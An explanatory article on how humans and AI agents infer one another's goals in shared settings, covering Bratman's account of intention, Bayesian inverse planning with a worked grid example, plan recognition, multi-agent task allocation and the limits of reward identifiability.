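# Inferring the Intentions of Humans and AI Agents in Shared Environments

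## What intention inference is and why shared settings need it

Intention inference is working out what another agent is trying to do from its actions. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Engineers want machines to do it too, because a machine that shares a road or a kitchen with others cannot rely on them to announce their plans.

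A person and a household robot are tidying a kitchen without speaking. Some plates are on the table and some are on the counter. The person lifts a plate from the counter and turns towards the table. She may be laying it for dinner, or she may be clearing up after lunch and heading for a cupboard just beyond it. The robot can help by bringing glasses if she is laying the table, or by carrying plates away if she is clearing up, but if it chooses wrong it undoes her work. It could wait a few seconds to see whether she puts the plate down or walks past the table, but a robot that always waits until it is sure is not much help.

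### Goals, plans and intentions

The robot has to distinguish the person's action, goal, plan and beliefs, which ordinary speech mixes together. Her action is the visible movement, such as lifting or turning. Her goal is the outcome she is trying to bring about, such as a laid table or a clear one. Her plan is a series of actions that leads to the goal, such as setting out plates and then glasses, and one goal usually allows many plans. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true, and they can badly mislead an observer when they are wrong. If she thinks the dirty plates on the counter are clean, she will carry one over to lay the table, and a robot that looks only at the dirty plate will conclude that she is not laying the table.

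An intention is a goal together with a commitment to a way of reaching it. The philosopher Michael Bratman contributed the idea of commitment. Many of his predecessors had tried to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs, but Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, pointed out a difference that this reduction misses. Someone who knows she cannot both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but she would be irrational to intend both. Intentions have to fit together because people use them to coordinate with their own later selves and with others. Bratman (1987) developed this into a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans that a person fills in as she goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this account, even the strongest desire is not an intention, because a desire need not commit anyone to act, whereas people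 tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it and to reason about how to carry it out.

An observer can predict more from someone's intentions than from their desires. If a robot knows only that a person would like a laid table, it can predict little, because she may also want to sit down. If it knows that she intends to lay the table, it can expect her to fetch glasses at some point and to keep looking if the first cupboard is empty.

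One of Bratman's own examples also shows that an action can fall well short of revealing an intention. He imagines an ambidextrous player playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but hitting either one earns a reward, so the player sensibly aims at both. If aiming at a target meant intending to hit it, she would have two intentions that she knows to be incompatible, and so she would be irrational, which she plainly is not. Bratman concludes that she can hit a target intentionally without having intended to hit it. Other philosophers disagree, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Hugh McCann's objection that the account multiplies intention-like states, and some writers doubt that intentions are under any special demand of consistency. On either view, an observer who watches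 only the player's left hand will misread her intentions.

Much of the technical literature uses "intention" to mean only the goal. This causes little confusion when there is one obvious way to reach the goal, but it causes more when two agents have the same goal and have chosen different ways to reach it.

### Ascribing goals to machines

In the kitchen, the robot infers the person's intentions, but she also has to infer the robot's, and it is not obvious that a robot has goals or beliefs. Daniel Dennett treated this as a question about prediction, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from its physics, or from its program if she knew it. In practice she does better to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will choose a sensible move. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*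 (2011), quotes Dennett's view that the matter is settled "pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs", a test that some computers clearly pass.

This is why the same methods can apply to people and to machines. A procedure that finds the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour works the same way whether the agent is a cook, a delivery robot or a language model, and nobody has to decide first whether machines have minds. But the stance assumes rationality, so it predicts well only to the extent that the other agent does what makes sense given its goals and beliefs, which both people and programs often fail to do.

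Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. In their editors' note to the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between scientific and engineering understandings of the term, and ask whether machines can have the benefits of human social reasoning without the pressures that shaped it, such as reputation and the risk of ostracism. A robot that only needs to know where the next plate is going can work without an answer. The question matters more for machines that have to respond to people's moods and loyalties, where it is less clear which behaviour is sensible.

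### What an agent can see and what it cannot

Researchers commonly write a shared setting down as a Markov game. In each round every agent chooses an action, the joint actions change a state that all of them share, and each agent receives a reward of its own. For *n* agents:

G = (S, A₁…Aₙ, T, R₁…Rₙ), where T(s′ | s, a₁…aₙ) is the probability that the next state is s′

S is the set of possible states, each specifying where every plate and every hand is. Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent *i*. The agent's reward function, Rᵢ, assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A goal is the simplest kind of reward function, with a high number for the laid table and a low one for everything else. Each agent also follows a policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

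The robot sees the state and, once the person moves, her action. It may know T well enough, since plates behave predictably. Her reward function, policy and beliefs are hidden. The basic game leaves out beliefs because every agent sees the whole state, but versions in which agents see only part of the state include them. Intention inference uses what the robot can see to estimate which rewards and beliefs would explain the person's actions so far, usually using Bayes' rule.

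Albrecht and Stone's (2018) survey of methods, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, defines a model of another agent broadly, as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent. The prediction may be its next action, the class of behaviour it belongs to, or its goals and plans. The survey assumes that the observer already knows which action the other agent took. For a robot with a camera, identifying that action is a separate and difficult problem, and many of the clean results in this literature assume it is solved.

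A robot could in principle learn to predict the person's next movement from her earlier ones, without inferring her goals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, describes this as generally implausible as a route to full understanding, because a strategy covers what an agent would do in every situation, most of which never arise, and most games have far too many strategies to search. It recommends looking for the causes of behaviour, such as preferences and private information. A goal is a compact cause of this kind. Once the robot knows that the person is laying the table, it can predict what she will do when a fork is missing, even if it has never seen that happen.

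### Shared, mixed and opposed interests

How much an agent needs to know about another's goal depends on how their interests relate. In a shared-goal setting, whatever is better for one agent is better for all of them. In an opposed setting, such as chess, one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Most of life consists of mixed-motive settings, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face when payoffs are reduced to rankings. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet by their rough keyword count, 10 to 15 per cent of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent work went to opposed games, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

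An agent can best do without intention inference in games of pure conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that in a two-player game of this kind, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the other player does. An agent can still do better by knowing its opponent, since real players have weaknesses to exploit. When agents need each other, an equilibrium strategy offers no such guarantee.

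Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the point with two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose between problems C and D. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row does not mind which problem they work on so long as they work together. If Row knows Column's preference, both choose C and both get their best result. If Row instead thinks Column is equally likely to choose C or D, C is worth 0.45 to Row on average and D is worth 0.5. Row therefore chooses D, and the two end up on different problems with payoffs of 0 and 0.5. Row would need to be about 52 per cent sure that Column will choose C before C became the better choice. Neither is selfish or careless, but both do worse because Row does not know what Column prefers.

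Knowing the other's goal is not always enough, though. In the Stag Hunt, another of their examples, two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. Each may know that the other would prefer the stag without knowing whether he will go for it. Each also needs to know the other's intention in Bratman's sense, which is what he has committed himself to doing.

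### Groups of people and AI systems

Adding machines to a group of people makes these inferences harder, partly because people cooperate in different ways. Dafoe and colleagues cite differences between children and adults, and between communities in the eastern United States and in Peru, so a model of human behavior that fits one user may fail on the next. They also report that self-driving cars that coordinated well with other autonomous vehicles had trouble with the assertiveness of human drivers, including their habit of inching forward at a junction.

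People also change their behaviour in response to the robot. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods assumed that the way an agent chooses its actions stays fixed, often with each action depending only on what the agent has just observed, because tracking a changing agent takes much more work. But a person who has watched the robot take away two plates will start to guard the third. The robot may then treat the guarding as evidence about her plans for dinner, when she is reacting to the robot. She may also misread the robot. If it stops with a plate in its gripper because its program is still computing, she may think it is offering her the plate. The robot then uses her response to that mistake as part of its evidence about her goal.

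Between AI agents from different makers, the problem is more often a mismatch of conventions, which are arbitrary ways of coordinating that work only if all parties share them. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on US driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian rules that have them pull to the left. A vision model described traffic scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The experimenters deliberately created the conflict, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these results do not estimate how often real vehicles would fail. Both models had the same goal, to let the ambulance through, but each could have inferred the other's goal correctly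 and still blocked the road because it also needed to know the other's policy.

### What a wrong inference costs

The most obvious harm is a collision, in which two agents move into the same space because at least one expected the other to go elsewhere. Hammond and colleagues observe that two autonomous cars on one road have nearly identical interests because a crash would harm each far more than overtaking could benefit it. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who walks fast while looking at a phone. A car can detect where he is heading, but it has to infer whether he knows the car is there.

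Wasted or conflicting work is less dramatic and probably much more common. Examples include the researchers who end up working on different problems and the robot that puts out glasses while the person stacks the plates.

The remaining harm comes when an assistant competently pursues the wrong goal. In the volume of Alon and colleagues, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe this weakness in SAMI, an assistant deployed on an online master's course at Georgia Tech. SAMI has had more than 11,000 users over ten semesters. It reads students' introductions and recommends classmates they might like to meet. If a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as her current home and match her with people there. Users frequently asked for corrections, some because the language model had misread them and some because their circumstances had changed.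 The result here is only a few useless introductions, but the problem is general. The mistake is hard to notice because the system still appears to work, and a more capable assistant will do more towards the wrong goal before somebody stops it.

In both cooperative AI reports, avoiding such outcomes depends on understanding others. Dafoe and colleagues put understanding first among four capacities that cooperation needs, ahead of communication, commitment (the ability to bind oneself credibly) and institutions. They define it broadly, saying that an agent understands another if it adequately takes into account the other's behaviour or the causes of that behaviour, whether through explicit reasoning or an evolved habit. Hammond and colleagues, who wrote about four years later with a focus on risk, list modelling other agents as one of three main remedies for miscoordination, along with communication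 and shared norms. They think it matters most when agents have little or no chance to communicate, as in split-second decisions.

They also expect miscoordination among agents with the same goal to ease as AI systems become more capable, but they do not expect conflict to ease in the same way. When two bargainers are unsure of each other's limits, each must weigh the chance of a better deal against the risk of refusal, and sometimes both ask for too much. Greater intelligence does not remove their incentive to hide or misstate their limits.

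Understanding the other side can even destroy cooperation that would otherwise have been possible. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When two players repeat the game and both know how many rounds there will be, each can predict that the other will defect in the last round, and therefore in the one before it. If both can follow this reasoning back to the first round, and each knows that the other can, they defect from the start.

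## Inferring a goal from observed actions

The standard way to estimate an agent's goal from its actions is inverse planning, which means finding the goal that would have made those actions sensible. Ordinary planning goes from a goal to actions. For example, a person who wants to lay the table works out that she needs plates and goes to get some. An observer can work out what she would do under each of several possible goals, then compare those plans with what she actually does.

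To infer an agent's goal, the observer first lists the candidate goals and gives each a prior probability, meaning its probability before any action is observed. For each goal, the observer works out how good each available action would be, then converts those values into the probability that an agent with that goal would take each action. When the agent acts, the observer uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals under which the action was most likely and lower the others.

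Most versions convert values into probabilities with the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely but never certain:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a, g))

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the current state and *g* is a candidate goal. The action's value, Q(s, a, g), is how well an agent with goal *g* can expect to do if it takes action *a* now and acts sensibly afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer divides each result by the total over all available actions to get probabilities that add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks its better actions. When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action.

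Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the observed actions:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) · ∏ P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

P(g) is the prior, and ∏ denotes the product of the action probabilities over every time step *t*. The observer again divides by the total, this time over all the goals. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the agent keeps the same goal throughout and that each action depends only on that goal and the current state.

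### A worked example

A person stands at (0, 0) on a grid. She wants to reach either A at (−2, 2) or B at (2, 2), and the observer initially considers the two goals equally likely. Each step takes her one square left, up or right. Q is minus the grid distance to the goal after the step, and β is 1.

If she wants A, a step left or up leaves a distance of 3, and a step right leaves 5. The values are therefore −3, −3 and −5, and their exponentials are about 0.050, 0.050 and 0.007. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 47 per cent for left, 47 per cent for up and 6 per cent for right. If she wants B, the probabilities for left and right are swapped.

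| First step | Probability if she wants A | Probability if she wants B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 47% | 6% | 88% |
| Up | 47% | 47% | 50% |
| Right | 6% | 47% | 12% |

A step up is equally likely for both goals, so the observer learns nothing about her goal from it. A step left is more than seven times as likely if she wants A, so seeing one raises the probability that she wants A to 88 per cent.

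An action that is uninformative in one place can be informative in another. A second step left would bring her to (−2, 0), directly below A, and raise the probability that A is her goal to 98 per cent. A step up from there would then multiply the odds on A by about 1.7, because up is the only step that would bring her closer to A, whereas someone heading for B could equally well go right.

The result also depends on the prior, which is the probability the observer gives each goal before seeing the person move. If this person has gone to B nine times out of ten, a single step left raises the probability of A only from 10 to 45 per cent, so B is still the better guess. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023), a review of methods for robots, lists this sensitivity to assumed priors as a weakness of Bayesian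 methods. It also credits them with being easy to interpret, because every assumption is written down as a probability.

The inference also depends on β. With β = 0.1, the same step left gives A a probability of only 55 per cent, because an observer who expects nearly random movement treats the step as weak evidence. Each of the first two steps left multiplies the odds on A by exp(2β), which is 7.4 when β is 1 and 1.2 when β is 0.1. With β = 0.1, the observer is still only 60 per cent sure after both steps, when she is standing directly below A. Too high a value can make the observer overconfident. With β = 5, one step left puts A above 99.99 per cent, even if she was only walking round a chair on her way to B. The meaning of β also changes between tasks. If the grid squares were half the size, every distance would double, and β would have to be halved to give the same answers.

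### Comparison with human judgments

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's guesses about goals follow this calculation. They showed 16 volunteers from MIT's pool short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, and told them it was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each place was to be the goal. The researchers collected ratings for 99 clips and compared the averages with the posteriors from several models.

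The models differed in the kinds of goal they allowed. In one, the alien had a single fixed goal. In another, the goal could change along the way, and another allowed a subgoal, a place to visit before the final one. To check whether any of these models were needed, the researchers added a simple rule that used only the latest movement and favoured whichever place it pointed towards.

Two further experiments varied the task. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four trips and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human answer, where 1 is perfect agreement.

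| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first column alone is weak evidence for inverse planning, because the simple rule scored 0.96 against 0.97 for the best model. On most clips the alien took a direct path, and all the models agreed. Better evidence comes from clips in which the alien walked round a wall that had a gap in it. Someone heading for B would have gone through the gap. Once the alien was past the wall, its next steps fitted A and B equally well, and the simple rule rated them about equal. People and the model with changing goals both rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because they took into account that the alien had not used the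 gap.

The third experiment shows how people avoid inventing goals. An observer could explain any path by adding a subgoal at every bend. But if goals with more subgoals have lower priors, Bayes' rule favors an extra subgoal only when it explains enough of the path to outweigh its lower prior. People's answers followed the same pattern. They inferred a stopping place when the alien made a large detour, and became more confident when it passed through the same square on several trips. They did not infer one when a wall explained the bend.

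No single model of human goal inference performed best in every experiment, and Baker and colleagues suggest adding a layer that infers which kind of goal applies. In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted best at β = 0.5, while the model with changing goals fitted best at β = 2.0. The fixed-goal model needed the lower value because it could explain detours only as noise. An observer that finds people surprisingly irrational may therefore have left out goals that would explain their actions.

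### Recognising a plan by its cost

The formula for noisy rationality needs a value for every action in every state and for every goal. A computer can calculate all of these values for a small maze, but not for larger problems. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) introduced a method that needs only two numbers per goal. The method uses classical planners, which are programs that take a starting situation, a set of actions with costs, and a goal, and return a sequence of actions that reaches the goal at a low total cost.

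For each goal *g*, the method asks the planner for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O*, and then for the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost determines how well the goal explains the observations:

Δ = cost(g, with O) − cost(g, without O)

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

If the observed actions are a large detour on the way to *g*, Δ is large and *g* becomes unlikely. If avoiding them would have required a worse plan for *g*, Δ is negative and *g* becomes likely. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the priors as before.

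In the grid example, the person moves from (0, 0) to (−1, 0). If she wants A, the shortest routes with and without that move both take four steps, so Δ is 0 and the likelihood is one half. If she wants B, the shortest route with the move takes six steps and the shortest without it takes four, so Δ is 2 and the likelihood is 0.12. The posterior for A is 81 per cent, a little below the 88 per cent from the full calculation. The two figures differ because the method compares only the best plan with the move and the best plan without it, regardless of how many plans there are, an approximation that Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge. Someone heading for B has two good alternatives to stepping left, and the method counts them as one.

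An earlier version of the method kept only goals for which the observed actions were part of an optimal plan. Ramírez and Geffner show why this was too strict, using the example of a walker who takes a slightly wandering path towards one of six places. The path doesn't fit an optimal plan for any of the six, so the earlier version would have rejected them all, including the walker's actual destination. The newer version ranks the places, and by the eleventh step it clearly favours the right one.

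They tested the method in six domains, including one in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. The observer saw between 10 and 100 per cent of the agent's actions. When it saw half of them, the method always ranked the true word among the most likely if it used an optimal planner, but this took about 24 minutes per problem on the hardware of the time. A planner that improved its answer for up to four minutes was equally accurate. A greedy planner that stopped at its first plan took 53 seconds, but the true word ranked among the most likely only 54 per cent of the time. In most of the other domains, the greedy planner was nearly as accurate as the optimal one and took only a few seconds.

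Path planning allows a further shortcut. Masters and Sardiña (2018), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain*, show that an observer can rank the goals in the same order using only the agent's starting point and present position. The distance already walked is the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cannot change the order. The observer only has to compare each goal's distance from the agent's present position with its distance from the start. This also explains the example of the alien that ignored the gap. B was close to the alien's starting point by way of the gap, so walking round the wall shortened the alien's distance to B by less than its distance to A.

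### Agents that plan badly

Both methods so far allow for an occasional poor step, but people also make poor plans. They start a task, realize they forgot a tool, and go back for it, or they use up something they will need later. The cost-difference method does especially badly when an agent uses up something it needs. Once the agent can no longer reach its goal, no plan for that goal includes the observed actions, so the method rules out the true goal just when the agent could use help.

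In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model mistakes as arising in planning instead. Their model agent looks ahead only a limited and variable distance. It searches until its search budget runs out, then commits to a partial plan for reaching the most promising situation it has found. It plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. These partial plans are close to Bratman's, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite him for the idea.

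The observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each new observation, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the observation and drops those that fit badly. It can bring back a dropped goal if the agent seems to be getting close to it. It extends a partial plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it never has to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

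One test domain was a maze with locked doors, three coloured gems, and keys that each open a single door. In one scene, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer to the blue gem, without realising that it needs two other keys to get there. It can no longer reach the gem, but the new method still infers that the blue gem is its goal. In another scene, the agent picks up one key, walks on, and turns back for a second. The noisily rational model continued to favour the yellow gem after the agent turned back, because it assigns a fair probability to actions that merely undo earlier ones. Eight people watched ten such scenes, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the new method's and 0.51 with the noisily rational model's. This was a pilot study, with too few people to show how much human judgments vary.

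The new method improved speed more clearly than accuracy. In the maze of keys and gems, it took 3.3 seconds to start and identified the right gem 74 per cent of the time. The noisily rational comparison method took 3,326 seconds to prepare and did no better than guessing among the three gems. A version of the comparison method that was given the agent's whole path in advance reached 80 per cent accuracy after three-quarters of the path, but no observer could use it in real time. In the smallest domain, a taxi problem with 125 states, the ordinary comparison method was faster than the new method and, after three-quarters of the path, more accurate (92 per cent against 67).

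Most of these tests used agents that planned exactly as the method assumed. When tested on paths from five human volunteers, the method identified the goal correctly 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the block-stacking domain after seeing three-quarters of the path. These results are respectable given that how the volunteers planned was unknown, but the group was again very small.

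### Inferring who is doing what

When several agents share a task, each needs to know which part the others are working on. Two cooks making a salad both want a salad, so inferring that goal does not help them divide the work. If both start chopping the tomato, neither is preparing the lettuce.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, extend inverse planning to this problem with a method they call Bayesian delegation. In place of a list of goals, each agent keeps a list of allocations, which say who is doing which subtask. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four: each cook takes a different one, in either of two ways, or both work on the same one. The probability of an allocation after the observed history is

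P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) · ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ exp(β · Q(sₜ, aᵢₜ, subtask of i))

The second product runs over the agents *i*, so an allocation is more probable when each agent's movement fits the subtask it assigns them. The prior rules out subtasks that nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that is still whole, and favours those that agents can finish quickly.

Each agent then acts on the allocation it considers most probable. If that allocation gives the agents different subtasks, each one predicts the others' movements and plans a route that avoids them. If it gives them the same subtask, each one plans as though a single controller were moving all of them, then carries out its own part of the plan. When updating its beliefs about the allocation, an agent uses only what everyone can see and ignores its private knowledge of what it was about to do. Because each agent reasons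 about itself as an outsider would, the agents are more likely to settle on the same allocation without communicating.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in three small grid kitchens based on the video game *Overcooked*, with three recipes. In self-play, where every cook runs the same program, two cooks using the method took 35 time steps on average. Cooks who did whatever they could finish soonest took 71, partly because a counter divides one kitchen and they never learned to pass things across it.

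Two of the comparisons help separate the effect of the prior from the effect of watching the other cook. Cooks with the same prior who never updated it took 38 steps, only slightly more than the full method. Cooks who updated but began by treating all allocations as equally likely took 50. In these kitchens, a sensible first guess about who should do what helped more than learning from the other's movements. Learning mattered more with three cooks, who took 35 steps with updating and 41 without. It also mattered in the divided kitchen, where neither cook could make the salad alone and they had to settle on the same order of work. Cooks who did not update often got stuck there, one holding a plate and the other a lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down.

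In a separate study, 45 people watched six scenes of two cooks at work and judged which subtasks each was doing. Bayesian delegation matched their judgments better than the four alternative models did. Wang and colleagues note a weakness, which is that a cook using Bayesian delegation cannot tell when its part of a joint subtask is over. After passing the lettuce across the counter, for example, it does not move on to the next subtask, even though it has nothing left to contribute.

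The subtasks here are all parts of one shared goal. An agent may also have a goal that refers to another agent's goal, such as helping it up a hill or keeping it from reaching the top. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people recognise such social goals, again with inverse planning over several agents. To recognise hindering, an observer must estimate the other agent's goal, since standing in a doorway hinders only someone who wants to go through it.

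### Language models as part of the recogniser

All these methods need to predict what a person with a given goal would do. A planner can make this prediction if someone has specified the rules of the task and the cost of each action. A language model can make a rough prediction without solving the planning problem, and it can use what the person says as well as what she does.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used a language model in this way in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*. A person and a robot arm built a structure together from nine coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's. The finished structure had to match both pictures.

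The robot initially assigned a probability of 25 per cent to each of four pictures that the person might have. For each picture, it prompted a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to predict which moves a person with that picture would plausibly make. It then prompted the model to rate how well those predictions matched the person's actual moves, and used the ratings in place of the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. The robot used separate calls to the model to choose its next move and handle the conversation. An ordinary program checked that the move was physically possible, for example that a raised piece had something under it.

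Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. All five finished the task with the first two versions. They took 5.2 steps on average with the full system, and 6.4 when the robot had the same language model but kept no estimate of the person's picture. The third version had learned the task by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with another program as its partner. Four of the five students gave up on it in frustration. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after working with the full system, 81.1 after the second version, and 57.1 after the third.

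The relevant comparison for goal inference is between the two versions with the language model, which differed by 1.2 steps among five people. That difference could easily be due to chance. The robot updated its estimate only twice in each session. The average probability of the correct picture rose both times, which suggests that the inference was working, but people could also talk to the robot, so some of the evidence may have come from what they said. The study is stronger evidence that the method can run with real people than that inferring their goals helped.

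A language model's judgment that certain moves fit a certain goal is also not a probability of the kind Bayes' rule requires. In the noisily rational model, someone can inspect β and the costs to see why one step left gave 88 per cent. The language model's answers have no comparable parameter, and moves it rates as twice as compatible with a goal may not be twice as likely. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty, meaning stated probabilities that match how often the system is right, among the things they still want to add.

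### Where the method becomes expensive or fails

Inferring a goal takes more computation as the number of possible goals grows. The cost-difference method solves two planning problems for each goal, so the 20 words in the block-stacking test required 40 runs of the planner. Combining goals adds many more, since a person who might want any selection of ten kitchen tasks done has 1,023 possible goals. In Bayesian delegation, the number of possible allocations grows even faster as agents join. With five subtasks, two cooks have 25 possible allocations and five cooks have 3,125.

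Each goal takes more computation to evaluate when plans are long. The largest problem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, in which a hacker attacks a set of servers, has about 10³⁰ states. The comparison method, which models the agent as noisily rational, needed five hours of preparation and then did no better than choosing at random among the 20 goals. Their own method took about six minutes to start, and its final guess was right 87 per cent of the time.

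Some systems avoid planning by using a neural network trained to infer a goal directly from observed movements. According to Hoffman and colleagues, such networks can capture more complicated relationships than simple Bayesian models. They also need a lot of data, and good data on people working with robots are hard to collect. Across both approaches, the review finds that most systems handle a narrow range of tasks and predict only a short time ahead.

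Goals are also harder to infer when the observer doesn't know what the agent believes. Baker and colleagues assume in their experiments that the alien can see the whole maze. If it did not know about the gap, walking round the wall would no longer be evidence against B. An observer who is unsure what the alien knows has to consider each goal together with each possible belief, so 20 goals and 50 beliefs make 1,000 combinations. Several combinations often explain the same actions equally well, in which case more computation can't show which one is correct.

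The hardest failure to notice occurs when the true goal is not on the observer's list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that they considered only finite sets of goals, whereas people can have infinitely many. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, however badly they all fit. Suppose the person on the grid is really going to a door at (−4, 0), which the observer does not know about. With β = 1, her first two steps left raise the probability of A to 98 per cent. Her third step takes her past A's column and away from A, but the probability of A still rises to 99 per cent, because the step fits B even worse. Her fourth step brings her to the door, and the observer is still 99 per cent sure that she wants A.

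The observer could notice the problem by checking the absolute probability of her steps under its best goal. Someone heading for A would take those four steps with a probability of about 0.0015, while someone choosing at random among left, up and right would take them with a probability of about 0.012, eight times higher. If the observer's list had included "none of these", crudely modelled as random movement, that entry would have gained on A from the third step onwards. For spatial goals, a robot can go further and spread its probabilities over every point it can reach, as some of the assistive systems in Hoffman and colleagues' review do. It can't do the same for a person's reasons for picking up a plate, because nobody can list them all.

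## Why actions alone do not settle the goal

Inverse planning ranks goals by how well each predicts the agent's actions, so it cannot separate goals that predict the same actions, even with perfect observations and unlimited time to compute. A goal or reward function is identifiable if unlimited observation would be enough to determine it. Most reward functions are not identifiable without further assumptions.

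Researchers study this problem mainly as inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The observer in the grid had to choose between only two goals, but a reward function can assign any number to any outcome, so there are infinitely many candidates. To separate this problem from the practical ones, theorists often assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward is then not due to a lack of data.

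### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Suppose someone's reward function gives zero to every outcome. No action is better than any other, so whatever she does is optimal. An observer who assumes only that people act optimally could therefore explain any behavior with the all-zero reward. Skalse and Abate recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in a 2000 paper, they acknowledged that many rewards can fit the same policy.

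The noisily rational model gets rid of the all-zero reward, because it predicts that someone who wants nothing will act at random. It does not get rid of rewards that differ by potential shaping, which pays a bonus for entering certain states and takes it back when the agent leaves them:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward by γ once for each step before the reward arrives.

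Suppose the woman in the kitchen cares only about a laid table, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 5 whenever she is holding a plate and 0 otherwise. The new reward adds 4.5 when she picks up a plate, subtracts 0.5 for each step she holds it and subtracts 5 when she puts it down. If she picks up a plate, holds it for one step and puts it down, the discounted changes add up to 4.5 − 0.45 − 4.05 = 0. The total is also zero if she holds the plate for ten steps, or forever. An observer therefore cannot tell a woman who only wants the table laid from one who also loves picking up plates and hates putting them down.

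Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart under each of the usual models of behaviour. Under the noisily rational model, the only sources of doubt are potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of a single action without changing the average. Suppose the woman's toaster burns the bread half the time, and she uses it every morning and eats whatever comes out. Good toast may be worth 10 to her and burnt toast −8, or the reverse. The average is 1 either way, so she behaves the same.

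If the observer assumes perfect rationality instead, even more rewards fit the same actions. Someone who always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. Under the noisily rational model, people make a mistake less often when it loses them more reward, so how often someone takes the second-best action indicates how much worse it is.

A robot often does not need to know which of the remaining rewards is right, because the ambiguity is harmless whenever the same response is best under all of them. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards both fit a noisily rational agent, they rank every policy in that environment in the same order. A robot that only has to decide whether to put bread in the toaster can do so correctly without knowing how the woman likes her toast. The same applies to short lists of goals. If she is laying the table for either her family or her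 guests, the robot should fetch glasses, and it can do so without knowing which group the table is for.

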